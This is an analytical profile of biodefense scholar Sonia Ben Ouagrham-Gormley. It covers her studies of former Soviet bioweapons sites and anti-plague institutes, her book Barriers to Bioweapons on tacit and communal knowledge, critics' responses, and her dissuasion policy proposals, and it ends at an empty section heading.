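# Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley: Career, Research and Views on AI and Biological Weapons

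## From Russian defense economics to the former Soviet weapons complex, 1988–2008

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is an associate professor at George Mason University's Schar School of Policy and Government and deputy director of its Biodefense Graduate Program. She studies why weapons programs succeed or fail, and argues that weak expertise and poor organization have hindered biological weapons programs more than shortages of materials have. People who doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) will make such weapons easy to build cite this view, while people who expect AI to supply the missing expertise dispute it. She came to the subject as an economist studying former Soviet factories and institutes.

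### The Soviet program and what it left

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans these weapons but has no formal verification system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly enlarged its program. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) traces the military's own laboratories back to 1928. In 1973 the government added Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian biotechnology enterprise but was funded by the Ministry of Defense. By the late 1980s the whole complex had about 50 institutes and 60,000 staff. Those figures come from a former deputy chief of Biopreparat and appear in *Biological Weapons* (2000), a review by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the program in 1992 and promised to obey the treaty.

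By then the funding had run out. An official of the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, told GAO that there might be 5,000 senior biological weapons scientists who posed a serious risk, and another 10,000 people with relevant skills. Kazakhstan inherited four main sites. Moscow had run all of them directly, so local officials knew little about the work there when Moscow cut off funding in 1991 and 1992.

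Conversion, the turning of a weapons factory or institute to civilian production, was meant to keep the buildings useful and the staff employed. The United States paid for some of it through Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR), its program to secure or dismantle former Soviet weapons facilities and to employ their scientists on civilian work. Work on biological facilities came later, since CTR's priorities from 1992 were nuclear weapons and fissile material, as Vogel noted in *Pathogen proliferation threats from the former Soviet bioweapons complex*. GAO put US spending on joint research with former biological weapons scientists at about $20 million for 1994 through 1999, with some $220 million planned for wider work with their institutes over the next five years. It warned that the larger sum might sustain the infrastructure and skills that the US government was worried about.

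### An economist of conversion

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's CV, on her George Mason University faculty page, lists degrees in languages, economics and defense policy, and none in the life sciences. She earned undergraduate degrees in applied foreign languages and English literature at the University of Paris X-Nanterre, finishing in 1988, and then a master's there that combined languages with economics and law. In 1992 she earned a postgraduate degree in strategy and defense policy from the Ecole des Hautes Etudes Internationales in Paris. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published her dissertation paper for that degree, on disarmament and the conversion of Russia's defense industry, in 1993.

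She stayed with the topic for her doctorate in development economics at the Ecole des Hautes Etudes en Sciences Sociales (EHESS). In 1995 and 1996 she was in Moscow, organizing exchanges of economics professors on a French government grant. In 1997 and 1998 she led a study of how the Russian defense industry was restructuring, interviewing enterprise directors, regional and municipal officials, military authorities and local university professors in 20 Russian cities. She defended her thesis, a regional analysis of conversion, in January 1999. Her shorter papers of the 1990s, which she signed Sonia Ben Ouagrham, include studies of single cities such as Severodvinsk, St. Petersburg and Vladivostok. She later used the same method, asking people in and around a plant how it ran and then comparing places, to study plants that had made biological weapons.

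### Monterey, Almaty and Stepnogorsk

In 1998 she joined the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), part of the Monterey Institute of International Studies in California, as a postdoctoral fellow. Kathleen Vogel, a chemist who became her most frequent co-author, held a fellowship there the same year. From 1999 to 2001 Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was director of research at the center's office in Almaty, Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan was a good place to work because its government, according to the foreword to CNS's *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan*, was far more open than Russia's about the former weapons sites on its soil.

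The best known of those sites was Stepnogorsk, a Biopreparat production plant with about 800 staff in 1991. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley later used the plant's trouble in taking over an anthrax weapon from another institute as evidence in her book. Its conversion to civilian work went badly. Bozheyeva and colleagues described how the government made the plant into a company in 1993 to produce goods such as medicines and syringes, and how the cost of heating, power and a large workforce made those goods too expensive to compete. A $5.8 million joint venture with an American firm, including $2.8 million from the US government, also failed. The partners had signed contracts before properly examining each other, they worked together badly, and the local utility cut off service because the company had not paid its bills. Kazakhstan stopped its funding in 1995. By 1998 the company had seven small offshoots,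 with 113 employees in total.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley organized a conference at Stepnogorsk on July 24–26, 2000, on dismantling former biological weapons facilities and the prospects for converting them. On the opening day, the US Energy Department announced four civilian projects for former weapons scientists at the site, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Non-Military Projects for Former Soviet BW Scientists* (2000). Only one, a $1.4 million project on food contamination, involved Kazakhstani laboratories; the other three went to Russian institutes. She and Vogel later wrote about the site's future in *Conversion at Stepnogorsk*, a paper that Cornell University's Peace Studies Program published in 2003.

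Kalmykov gave a more cheerful account of Stepnogorsk in *A Conversion Program Success Story*. He described how two US agencies helped staff there set up a new organization that offered environmental and commercial testing, although he too wrote that it had difficulty deciding what to sell. Only some of the staff shared in this success. Most of the plant's equipment had stood untouched for years by 1999, and American specialists had judged that its buildings fell short of international standards for making pharmaceuticals.

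From 2001 until she left for George Mason in 2008, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley worked at the CNS office in Washington as a senior research associate. She was founding editor-in-chief of the *International Export Control Observer*, a monthly on weapons proliferation and the export rules meant to slow it. From 2004, she also taught a spring course on weapons of mass destruction in the former Soviet Union at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS). George Mason University gives the end of that post as 2008 in her biography and 2007 in her CV, where the last course listed is from spring 2007.

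### The anti-plague study

Her most detailed work of these years was a study of the Soviet anti-plague system, which few outsiders had heard of. This network of disease-control institutes and stations watched for plague, anthrax and other dangerous infections, and it also contributed to the biological weapons program. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonproliferation group, paid for the study. According to Izvekova's *International Assistance for Anti-plague Facilities in the Former Soviet Union*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and her CNS colleague Raymond Zilinskas led the work, with researchers from CNS and from the former anti-plague institute in Almaty.

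During fieldwork from 2002 to 2004, the team visited facilities, interviewed their staff and commissioned written reports from them. Bakyt Atshabar, the director of the Almaty institute, helped the team gain access. *The Soviet Anti-Plague System* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, Melikishvili and Zilinskas, 2006) thanks him for access to 46 institutes and stations, while *The Anti-plague System in the Newly Independent States, 1992 and Onwards* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, Melikishvili and Zilinskas, 2008) gives the number as 45. One researcher traveled to Belarus and learned that it had never had an anti-plague system, so the team wrote a chapter on its public health service instead. Nearly all the scientists who talked to the team asked to remain anonymous, so outsiders have little means of checking what any one of them said.

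Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2006), in *Growth of the Anti-Plague System during the Soviet Period*, explained how the anti-plague system, a health service, came to serve the military. A few institutes supervised regional stations, which supervised field stations, and the Mikrob institute in Saratov set the methods for the whole system. At its height in the 1960s and 1970s, the system employed more than 14,000 people, about half of them scientists. From 1960 Mikrob kept a central database of everything the field teams found and received more than 15,000 documents a year. Parts of the system took on tasks for the defensive side of the weapons program, code-named Problem 5, in the 1960s and for the offensive side, code-named Ferment, in the 1970s. Military officers took charge of the institutes in Saratov and Rostov, and the other institutes' results passed through those two. The armed forces could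 therefore draw on the whole network while only a small part of it did secret work.

In *Plagued by Errors*, a March 2006 article in *Arms Control Today*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguished three degrees of involvement in weapons work at the Soviet anti-plague institutes. Probably the largest group of scientists contributed unknowingly, because the military used their research without telling them. Elsewhere, small teams worked on secret projects whose purpose only the team leader knew. A few major institutes took a more active part. The one at Volgograd did only weapons work, while all the other institutes continued their public health work. Her account went well beyond what Bozheyeva and colleagues had been able to establish in 1999, when they wrote that the institutes had no direct links with the weapons facilities of the military or Biopreparat, though they did not rule out a role in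 offensive work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that Biopreparat was one of two agencies that funded the institutes' weapons-related tasks, and that scientists from military institutes visited the Rostov institute every year to review its work.

In *What Non-Proliferation Policy for the Soviet Anti-Plague System?*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, Melikishvili and Zilinskas (2006) argued that whether this work violated the BWC depended on each person's role. They considered defensive work legal. Officials who ordered tasks for Ferment violated the treaty, because it obliges each state to prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory. Scientists who knowingly acquired or developed pathogens for offensive use probably violated it too, but the treaty does not cover research alone, and scientists could not be held responsible for findings that others misused without their knowledge.

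Her magazine article puts the system at "more than 80" facilities and her history puts it at "over 100", but their detailed counts are nearly the same: 87 in the late 1970s and about 88 on the eve of the Soviet collapse (six institutes, 29 regional stations and about 53 field stations). The field stations probably account for the difference, though she does not say so. The authorities opened some of them for a single outbreak and closed them afterward, so a count of every facility that ever existed under Soviet rule would exceed the count for any one year. "More than 80" is the safer figure for the system at a given date.

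After 1991 the network split into separate national systems. Facilities lost on average half their budgets and 40 percent of their staff, and in 2004 senior scientists with 25 to 30 years of experience earned between $20 and $100 a month. Disease surveillance fell by 60 percent. Field campaigns that had lasted two or three months shrank to a week or two, and some areas had received no visits since the Soviet Union dissolved. Several governments wanted to merge the system into their ordinary sanitary services, and dropped the idea only after a plague outbreak in Kazakhstan in 1999. The team also found broken fences and alarms, pathogen collections secured with ordinary padlocks or wax seals, and new employees whose backgrounds nobody had checked.

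Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and colleagues regarded the theft of pathogens and "brain drain", the recruitment of scientists by hostile states or groups, as serious risks. They were less worried about stolen equipment, since most of it was obsolete or broken. They inferred the danger from bad conditions and had no actual case to cite. At a panel in November 2005, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said that the study had found no evidence of proliferation since the Soviet breakup, but that poor record-keeping would make such evidence hard to find, according to Government Executive's *Defense Department helps secure former Soviet 'antiplague' sites*. Her article reports that most intruders were drunk or looking for scrap metal, and that most of the staff who left were technicians and support workers.

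She thought a terrorist group would be attracted partly by the staff's practiced ability to work in the field with simple equipment. Such skill, which people gain by practice and cannot fully write down, is called tacit knowledge, and it became the center of her later work. In her 2006 article, she already named brain drain as the greatest danger, though she asked donors to secure the pathogen collections first and support the scientists second.

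She based her recommendations on a distinction between two kinds of facility. The Soviet state had built the Biopreparat plants for weapons, with civilian work as a cover, so they needed conversion, which meant finding a new purpose and funding a transition that might never end. The anti-plague stations already had a public health purpose and needed what the 2006 policy paper calls "re-conversion", or help in doing only that work. Re-conversion has a clear end, and donors can measure its success.

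In her view, CTR had overlooked the anti-plague stations' need to keep collecting microbes from nature to predict outbreaks. CTR aimed to gather dangerous material at a few well-guarded sites, which suited weapons plants that had lost their mission. Closing the stations would reduce the security risk but make outbreaks harder to foresee. She did not object to moving the stations' collections if the transfers were secure, and she did not criticize Kazakhstan's plan to hold all its dangerous strains at the Almaty institute. CTR's security upgrades and research projects had reached only three facilities, and the projects employed 52 scientific staff.

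She wanted security measures to fit each type of site. Central institutes with permanent collections needed guards, alarms and computerized records, while a regional station that held strains for some months needed only secure refrigerators and an alarm system. Field teams mostly needed vehicles and satellite phones. She wanted research grants to go to experienced scientists whether or not they had worked on weapons. She asked European governments to pay for disease surveillance, if only out of self-interest, and suggested that Europe and Canada approach the Russian institutes, which remained closed to foreign cooperation.

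### The briefings and US assistance

She presented the findings to policymakers before they were published. On November 11, 2004, she presented them in Vancouver to Hans Blix, the former UN weapons inspector, and his commission on weapons of mass destruction. On November 9, 2005, she briefed Senator Richard Lugar, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and former senator Sam Nunn. The two men were behind CTR, often called the Nunn-Lugar program. Nunn was also co-chairman of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which had paid for the study.

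US assistance grew after the Lugar and Nunn briefing, but it was already growing before then, so the briefing may have helped sustain the funding but cannot have started it. Andrew Weber, a Pentagon adviser on CTR who had commented on the team's draft, told the November 2005 panel that his department had budgeted $61 million for security at facilities in six countries in fiscal 2006, up from $2 million in 1998. He dated the big increase to the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. Five of the former Soviet states with anti-plague facilities still had no Pentagon program. Izvekova, writing before the briefing, had also described plans for central reference laboratories in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan.

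According to a Nuclear Threat Initiative chronology, Lugar met officials in Kazakhstan's capital in August 2006 who spoke of building diagnostic laboratories, protecting biological facilities better and doing more joint research with Americans. By January 2008 Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and colleagues reported dramatic improvements at some sites in Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Georgia. They still found the role of anti-plague facilities in CTR "wanting", and complained that European countries had given the system no help. The last complaint was too sweeping, since Izvekova had listed several European Union research projects that employed scientists from the Almaty institute.

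The largest result in Almaty came later, when the Pentagon funded a $102 million laboratory for the institute that was due to open in September 2015. In *Why The U.S. Is Building A High-Tech Bubonic Plague Lab In Kazakhstan*, Dalton describes visiting the construction site. The head of the Pentagon's threat reduction office in Kazakhstan told him that the aim was to keep people with dangerous knowledge employed. Atshabar, who had let the CNS team into the stations a decade before and was to run the laboratory, talked about cholera and about the rodents and fleas that arrive with pipelines from China.

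## The interviews with weapons scientists and the book Barriers to Bioweapons

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley joined George Mason's biodefense program as an assistant professor in August 2008 and became an associate professor in August 2014. She did her best-known work in those six years. With Vogel, she recorded an oral history of the American and Soviet biological weapons programs, and she used it to explain why such programs so often disappoint their funders.

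### The oral history

The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, gave $300,000 for the project. According to her CV at George Mason University, she and Vogel interviewed about 50 people. The interviews took place in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan between 2008 and 2012. They talked to technicians, managers and administrators as well as scientists, because they wanted to know how a whole program ran. They also invited some of these people to speak to live audiences. American veterans spoke at George Mason in March 2009, and Soviet veterans spoke there and at Cornell University a year later.

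The project produced a 30-minute documentary, *The Anthrax Diaries*, in December 2011, with $44,000 from Cornell and the Federation of American Scientists. The film is more about ethics than proliferation, and follows the effect of weapons work on the Soviet scientists' lives. Many of them had trained as physicians and taken the Hippocratic Oath, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *The Anthrax Diaries, A Documentary, Examines Secret Bioweapons Programs* (2015). The team also planned an hour-long version and a website with every transcript in English and Russian. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley later said in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, that the money ran out when only some of the interviews were online, which means other researchers can check only part of her evidence.

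Interviews like these are good evidence of how people worked, including who could talk to whom, what they chose to write down, and what happened when a superior demanded results. They are weaker evidence of what a program achieved as a whole. Secrecy confined most participants to a small part of the work, and Biopreparat's scientists learned of the military's plans partly through conversations with military colleagues. The Americans were also recalling a program that had ended in 1969, some 40 years earlier. People who spent their careers on difficult work also have some reason to emphasize its difficulty.

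Many of the weapons scientists at first said that terrorists could make biological weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that when she asked a Russian scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, he said that of course they could. She then asked him to go through the work stage by stage. At each stage he thought of something else the group would have to know, or another specialist it would need, and he ended by admitting that it was not so simple. Veterans of the American weapons program changed their minds in the same way.

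She concludes that experts overlook how much their own skill contributes. This is plausible, but her questions may have influenced the answers, since anyone asked to list the requirements of a job will find some. The interviews give reason to distrust an expert's quick judgment that the work is easy, but they do not measure how hard it would be for any particular group.

### Three mistaken beliefs

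In her article *Barriers to bioweapons*, published in *International Security*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued that having the right information and experts does not guarantee a weapon, because the result also depends on how a program organizes and manages its people. She based the argument on the American and Soviet programs and applied it to the smaller programs of South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve agent in 1995. Her book of the same name, published by Cornell University Press in 2014, added Iraq.

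In the book, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disputes three beliefs, one of which is that biological weapons must be easy to make because the materials are easy to get. She thinks analysts believe this because they learned their field by studying nuclear weapons, where the hardest step is an early one, producing enriched uranium or plutonium in large, specialized plants. Pathogens and laboratory equipment have ordinary civilian uses, but living organisms change and react to their surroundings and handling, so staff have to learn by trial and error at every stage after acquiring them. In a favorable review, *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, Adalja (2015) saw this shift of attention from acquiring materials to the long work that follows as the book's main challenge to the usual view.

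Another belief is that any training in biology is enough, and that someone who wasn't involved in an experiment can repeat it from the published paper. The last belief is de-skilling, the claim that a new technology lets untrained people do what once required experts. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that machines usually automate only some of the steps and create new problems that take experience to recognize and solve.

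### Tacit and communal knowledge

Her replies depend on a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge that economists and sociologists of science had already developed. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down, such as protocols, designs and published papers. Tacit knowledge, the practiced skill she had noticed among the anti-plague staff, passes between people who work together. Following the sociologist Harry Collins, she divides tacit knowledge into two kinds. People could put the first kind into words, but they notice it only when they work side by side. The second depends on habits too deep or too complicated to describe, and newcomers pick it up only through long collaboration.

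Another example she takes from Collins is about measuring the quality of sapphire. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported values so high that Western colleagues suspected them of inventing the numbers. After the Soviet collapse, a Russian physicist visited a British laboratory and demonstrated the method, which involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread. The Soviet team had greased the thread with oil from their own skin, while others used animal fat. The British needed about a year of practice to match the results. She thinks seeing the demonstration mattered as much as learning the technique, because people who have seen that something is possible will keep trying through repeated failures.

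Communal knowledge is knowledge that a team produces together and no single member fully holds. A weapons program needs microbiologists, production engineers, animal specialists and explosives experts, so hiring one of them brings only a fraction of what the team knew. Teams also lose knowledge when people leave or stop practicing. In the early 2000s, the United States had trouble remaking a material for its Trident missile warheads, partly because specialists had retired.

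In her account, civilian expertise is only a starting point for weapons work. Vector, a Soviet institute founded in the 1970s, recruited leading virologists to work under a well-known smallpox expert. They still spent about five years learning weapons work, with help from experienced weapons scientists at another institute. Veteran American weapons scientists told her they took about two decades to feel they knew their agents well enough. Skill with one organism also helps little with another, so a group that fails and switches to a new agent has to start almost from the beginning.

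### The transfer to Stepnogorsk

The Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, whose later conversion Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had studied, had to produce an anthrax weapon that another Soviet institute had developed. The designers sent a sample and 400 pages of documents, which covered almost everything that can be put on paper. The staff at Stepnogorsk tried for two years to produce the weapon and failed.

The plant then asked the designers to come in person. Even with them on site, the work took three more years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls this reinvention. A new site has different equipment and staff with different experience, who have to adapt the process until it becomes a different one.

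This is strong evidence that trained professionals with state support could not repeat the work quickly from documents alone. It is weaker evidence that documents can never be enough, because nobody knows what the plant would have achieved in a third or fourth year on its own. The program's secrecy also kept institutes apart, so Soviet rules, rather than the limits of written instructions, may have caused some of the delay. The transfer eventually succeeded, so the need for tacit knowledge delayed a government that could bring in the designers and wait five years, but did not stop it. A group without access to such people would face a much higher barrier.

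### Organization and secrecy

Because skill passes between people, the book treats how a program brings them together as a cause of its success or failure. Factors inside the program include its structure, its management style, and whether staff from different professions trust and understand one another. People learn more when they work close together, move between divisions and can admit mistakes. Someone also has to follow the project from start to finish and fit the parts together.

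Other factors are external. Foreign help is useful only if the recipients know enough to absorb it. Political leaders can neglect a program or interfere with its science, and unstable funding interrupts the work. Location also matters because materials and conditions vary from site to site. The American program had excellent scientists, but about a dozen agencies had a say in it. In her view, it lacked anyone like General Leslie Groves, who ran the project that built the atomic bomb and kept political leaders committed to it. As a result, the American projects stopped and started.

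Secrecy makes most of this worse, because the measures that hide a program also stop its people from learning. Managers split the work among separate sites and tell each team as little as possible, so a scientist who is stuck may not know that a colleague elsewhere has solved the same problem. Managers also choose people they trust to keep quiet, whether or not those people are qualified. Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyalists, and a dentist ran one of South Africa's facilities.

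Fear also hinders weapons work. Nolan (2016), in *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development*, highlighted the book's account of Soviet scientists who, under KGB surveillance, falsified results or followed orders for work they expected to fail. Results improved when the government relaxed the rules for selected projects. This is some of the best evidence for the theory because the comparison is within a single program, where much else stayed constant. Nolan also noted that excessive secrecy held back the American program in its early years, long before any treaty banned such work.

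The podcast's host suggested that these programs may have failed because dictators and cults run laboratories badly, in which case a better manager might succeed in secret. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that any covert program has to put loyalty ahead of competence. Her cases cannot show which explanation is right, because a dictatorship, the apartheid government or a cult ran every treaty-breaking or underground program in the book.

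### Five programs compared

The book gives these figures for its five cases:

| Program | Duration | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | $35 billion (estimate) | Several weapons using long-known agents; work on engineered pathogens stayed exploratory |
| United States | 27 years | About $700 million | A small arsenal of bombs, and no missiles to deliver the agents |
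| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years alone | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassination only |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | About $10 million | Failure at every stage |

The comparison between the superpowers is the strongest evidence for her argument. The Soviet Union spent about 50 times as much as the United States and had a 20-year head start, yet she judges that the two programs had achieved about the same by the 1960s. The cost figures are rough, because the Soviet one is an estimate and the Iraqi one covers only part of the program, but the gap between the superpowers is so large that it would remain even if the figures were well off.

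The table is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that differences in money and expertise determined how far each program got. Generally, the programs that spent more got further, and they also began with more experienced people. Aum Shinrikyo relied on novices, and Iraq and South Africa relied mostly on scientists with no weapons experience. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not deny that money and training matter. But with five programs and at least seven factors, the comparison cannot show how much of each failure was due to organization.

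### The 2016 roundtable

Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) reviewed *Barriers to Bioweapons* in a roundtable for H-Diplo, an online network for scholars of diplomacy and international history, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied to them. The reviewers agreed with her that biological weapons are much harder to make than most analysts had assumed. They had more doubts about how she measured success and what she could prove from her cases.

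Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who had made a similar argument about nuclear programs, complained that the book never defines success. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley pointed to a footnote in the first chapter that defines a working weapon as one that "when delivered can produce mass casualty effects", and conceded that it belonged in the main text. By that standard the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, although their armed forces were dissatisfied, and the other three programs failed.

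Her answer settles which programs produced a weapon, but in the book she also judges programs by whether they met expectations, and the two standards can conflict. The clearest case is South Africa's program, which Hymans noted was mainly meant to make assassination weapons, and death squads used those weapons extensively. The program therefore succeeded by its sponsors' definition even though it failed by hers. She did not answer that point, so this part of the objection stands.

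The definition also limits what her thesis covers. Adalja raised the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed people in the United States, and a US government project that made a small quantity of a harmless substitute from commercially available materials. He concluded that such cases miss the book's point because it is about weapons for large-scale use. That is a fair defense, but it also means the book is not evidence that small attacks are unlikely.

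Hymans also pointed to the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military facility at Sverdlovsk, which he wrote might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown toward the city. A program could apparently come close to mass killing years before it had a weapon that would satisfy an army. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the leak was an accident and that the anthrax was still under development, because the production process was completed only in the early 1980s, at Stepnogorsk. She wrote that an agent does not count as a weapon until its makers have also worked out and tested a way to deliver it.

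She is right about the definition, but Hymans was asking about the danger, and an unfinished agent can still kill. His objection holds for large state programs. It is much weaker for small groups, because the leak came from a military facility that drew on decades of state work.

Hymans also asked how the Soviet program achieved anything if its organization was as bad as she said. Iraq used a similar model and did far worse. He suggested that the size and fragmentation of the Soviet program had protected its scientists from Moscow, while Iraqi scientists had no such protection from Saddam Hussein. She said this was mistaken, because Stalin's favorite biologist, Trofim Lysenko, had helped destroy a generation of competent scientists, and the KGB and the Communist Party later had people in every facility. She added that South Africa's scientists were completely free from political control,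 and that their director used this freedom to enrich himself.

The South African case proves that freedom is not enough, but not that Soviet and Iraqi scientists were equally constrained. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's own explanation of the Soviet successes comes close to his. She says that some facility directors and politicians overcame the system's faults, though fragmentation kept their advances from spreading. If good directors could protect their staff, local autonomy probably did help, and she needs some way to measure it. Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, had wanted a table that rated every program on every factor, but she thought it might oversimplify how the factors interact. Without such a table, readers cannot easily tell whether bad organization predicted bad results or whether she looked harder for bad organization where results were poor.

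Philip Egert, who had worked on weapons systems for 30 years, thought that her framework suited states better than terrorists. It left out basic needs such as steady electricity, and it ignored the choice terrorists face between years of uncertain laboratory work and a cheap conventional attack. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley largely agreed. She said that power cuts were common in the Soviet Union too, but accepted that Aum Shinrikyo, with its money and stable base, had operated more like a state than most terrorist groups do. Both factors Egert raised make a terrorist program less likely to succeed, so they support her conclusion. They also show how little evidence she has about terrorists, since it comes from one group whose staff had almost no relevant training.

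Montgomery, who also questioned Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's policy advice, argued that the Soviet program was a poor test of whether genetic engineering could produce new weapons, because it was so badly run that he wondered how it had produced anything useful. She did not answer this argument directly. In her reply to Hymans, she blamed political intrusion, secrecy and fragmentation for the program's failure to produce engineered weapons. That explanation supports Montgomery's argument, because if bad organization caused the failure, it is weak evidence of what a well-run program could do with the same techniques.

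Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable, asked which skills CRISPR would still require, which it would make unnecessary, and how anyone would find out. Scientists had announced this gene-editing method in June 2012, when the book was nearly finished. In the book, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley discusses laboratory-made viruses and genes and argues that practical skill remained essential to that work. But experience with those methods cannot show how much skill a later one requires, and she does not mention CRISPR in her reply.

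## Her policy proposals and advisory work at George Mason

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley sees skill and organization as the main barriers to biological weapons. In the last chapter of *Barriers to Bioweapons* and in a series of articles, she concluded that governments that concentrate on controlling materials are neglecting what most often makes programs fail. She would keep export controls and other limits on materials, but she wants governments to do more to prevent people from gaining or keeping weapons skills. She also wants them to stop telling the world that these weapons are easy to make.

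### Dissuasion

She calls one of her proposals dissuasion, which means persuading states or groups not to start a weapons program by showing that it would be hard, costly and likely to fail. In "Dissuading Biological Weapons Proliferation", a 2013 article in *Contemporary Security Policy*, she argued that the defenses many countries built after the September 11 and anthrax attacks of 2001 were doing the opposite. Those programs were "more persuasive than dissuasive", according to the abstract in Pandora Report's *Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Bioweapons Proliferation*, because they were based on an account that stressed the benefits of the weapons and ignored the difficulty of making them. In the book, she puts US biodefense spending since 2001 at more than $60 billion. She adds that well-publicized failures, such as false alarms from air sensors in major cities, also made the United States look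 vulnerable.

Her best evidence that alarm attracts proliferators is a remark by Ayman al-Zawahiri, then deputy head of al-Qaeda. He said of biological weapons that "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying in public that they could be made with simple materials. Egert singled out this passage in the roundtable by Eden and colleagues. The remark shows that public alarm can give a terrorist group the idea, but not that spending on defenses had the same effect or that a more discouraging message would have deterred al-Qaeda. Aum Shinrikyo pursued biological weapons years before the spending began.

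In the fall of 2013, while the United States was pressing Syria to hand over its chemical weapons, articles in the *Washington Post* and the *National Interest* warned that Syria's biological weapons were a deadlier threat. She considered this alarmist and replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the articles gave no tangible evidence. She pointed out that Iraq had needed three years of exploratory research when it revived a lapsed program in 1983, so Syria could hardly produce a stockpile quickly in the middle of a war. She also acknowledged that there was little public information about Syria's program. Her comparison therefore gives good reason to doubt that Syria could move as fast as the articles assumed, but it doesn't show that Syria had no biological weapons.

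More recently, she has argued against a rival policy, deterrence by denial, which aims to build defenses so good that an attacker would see no point in attacking. *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons* (Parthemore and Weber, 2021) proposed such a policy during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared it with dissuasion in a chapter for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's 2024 collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues. She argued that defenses are still weak, so a government that relies on them to deter attacks may encourage states and terrorists to try. In a passage that appears in George Mason University's *Are We Fighting the Wrong Battle in the War of Bioweapons?*, she wrote that reinforcing the existing barriers "would yield greater benefits at a much lower cost".

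Her objection to denial depends on defenses staying weak, so it would become less convincing as they improved. Governments could also pursue both policies, paying for vaccines and disease surveillance while no longer describing the weapons as easy to make. She told Hear This Idea that natural outbreaks are probably a much more likely danger than bioterrorism, and these defenses would help against both.

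Dissuasion has a more serious weakness, which is that its message has to remain true. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* also finds denial inadequate on its own, but for the opposite reason. It holds that new biotechnology has lowered the barriers so far that defenses cannot keep up with the number of possible attackers. If that is right, telling attackers that they will fail becomes less convincing every year. Curran and Eyal, in another chapter of the collection by Bertherat and colleagues, argue that a pathogen able to cause a pandemic is useless as a weapon because nobody can control where it spreads. That argument would hold however easy the pathogen became to make.

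Montgomery raised a different objection in the 2016 roundtable. He asked why adversaries shouldn't be allowed to waste their efforts on the weapons if they are so difficult. He recalled that in the late 1970s the United States let Iran buy lasers that it knew might be used to enrich uranium, because officials thought the method would not work. A program would also give useful warning of a country's intentions. Aum Shinrikyo's leader, Shoko Asahara, suspected that American talk of easy weapons was a trick to lure terrorists into trying.

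Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that ignoring a program would amount to promoting weapons that a treaty bans. Ignoring it would be safe only if the weapons were impossible to make and governments knew what their enemies could do. She noted that the Americans and Soviets had made such weapons, and that US intelligence had a poor record of judging biological programs. Leaving a program alone would also give it the years of steady work it most needs.

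That last point is her strongest, because it follows directly from her research. Her reply also means that a government trying to dissuade people can honestly say the weapons are very difficult to make, but not that they are impossible. She did not really answer Montgomery's point about warning, and she later accepted part of his argument, telling Hear This Idea that it would in a way be good for nonproliferation if a chatbot's false information led someone to waste their resources.

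### Former weapons scientists

To prevent brain drain, CTR and similar programs paid former Soviet weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that in the early 2000s this was her instinct too. She changed her mind when she learned from the oral history interviews how differently the facilities had worked.

At some institutes, scientists had mostly developed personal skills. Paying them to stay might preserve those skills, but not a whole team's knowledge. At others, the important knowledge was communal, so a grant that kept the same team working on the same pathogens also preserved its weapons knowledge. The team could later move abroad together or help Russia restart its program. GAO had warned in 2000 that US money might sustain dangerous skills, and her distinction suggests that this was most likely at the institutes with communal knowledge.

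In the book, she also criticizes CTR for tying its support to particular institutes. Scientists who left an institute lost their funding even if a secret program could still have used them, while technicians who posed little threat kept theirs. She would focus on the people and teams that pose the greatest risk and pay them to move into other fields. The Pentagon's later laboratory in Almaty still followed the older approach.

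Her proposal depends on unused skills fading, but she does not know how fast they do. In the same interview, she said she had tried to measure the rate and found that it varied with the setting. She also thought that Soviet veterans would still have an advantage over newcomers after 30 years away from weapons work. Breaking up a team therefore reduces the danger without ending it, and could leave more scientists looking for work, which the original programs tried to prevent. It would also be a bad policy for the anti-plague stations, which needed their experienced staff.

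### Limits on publishing research

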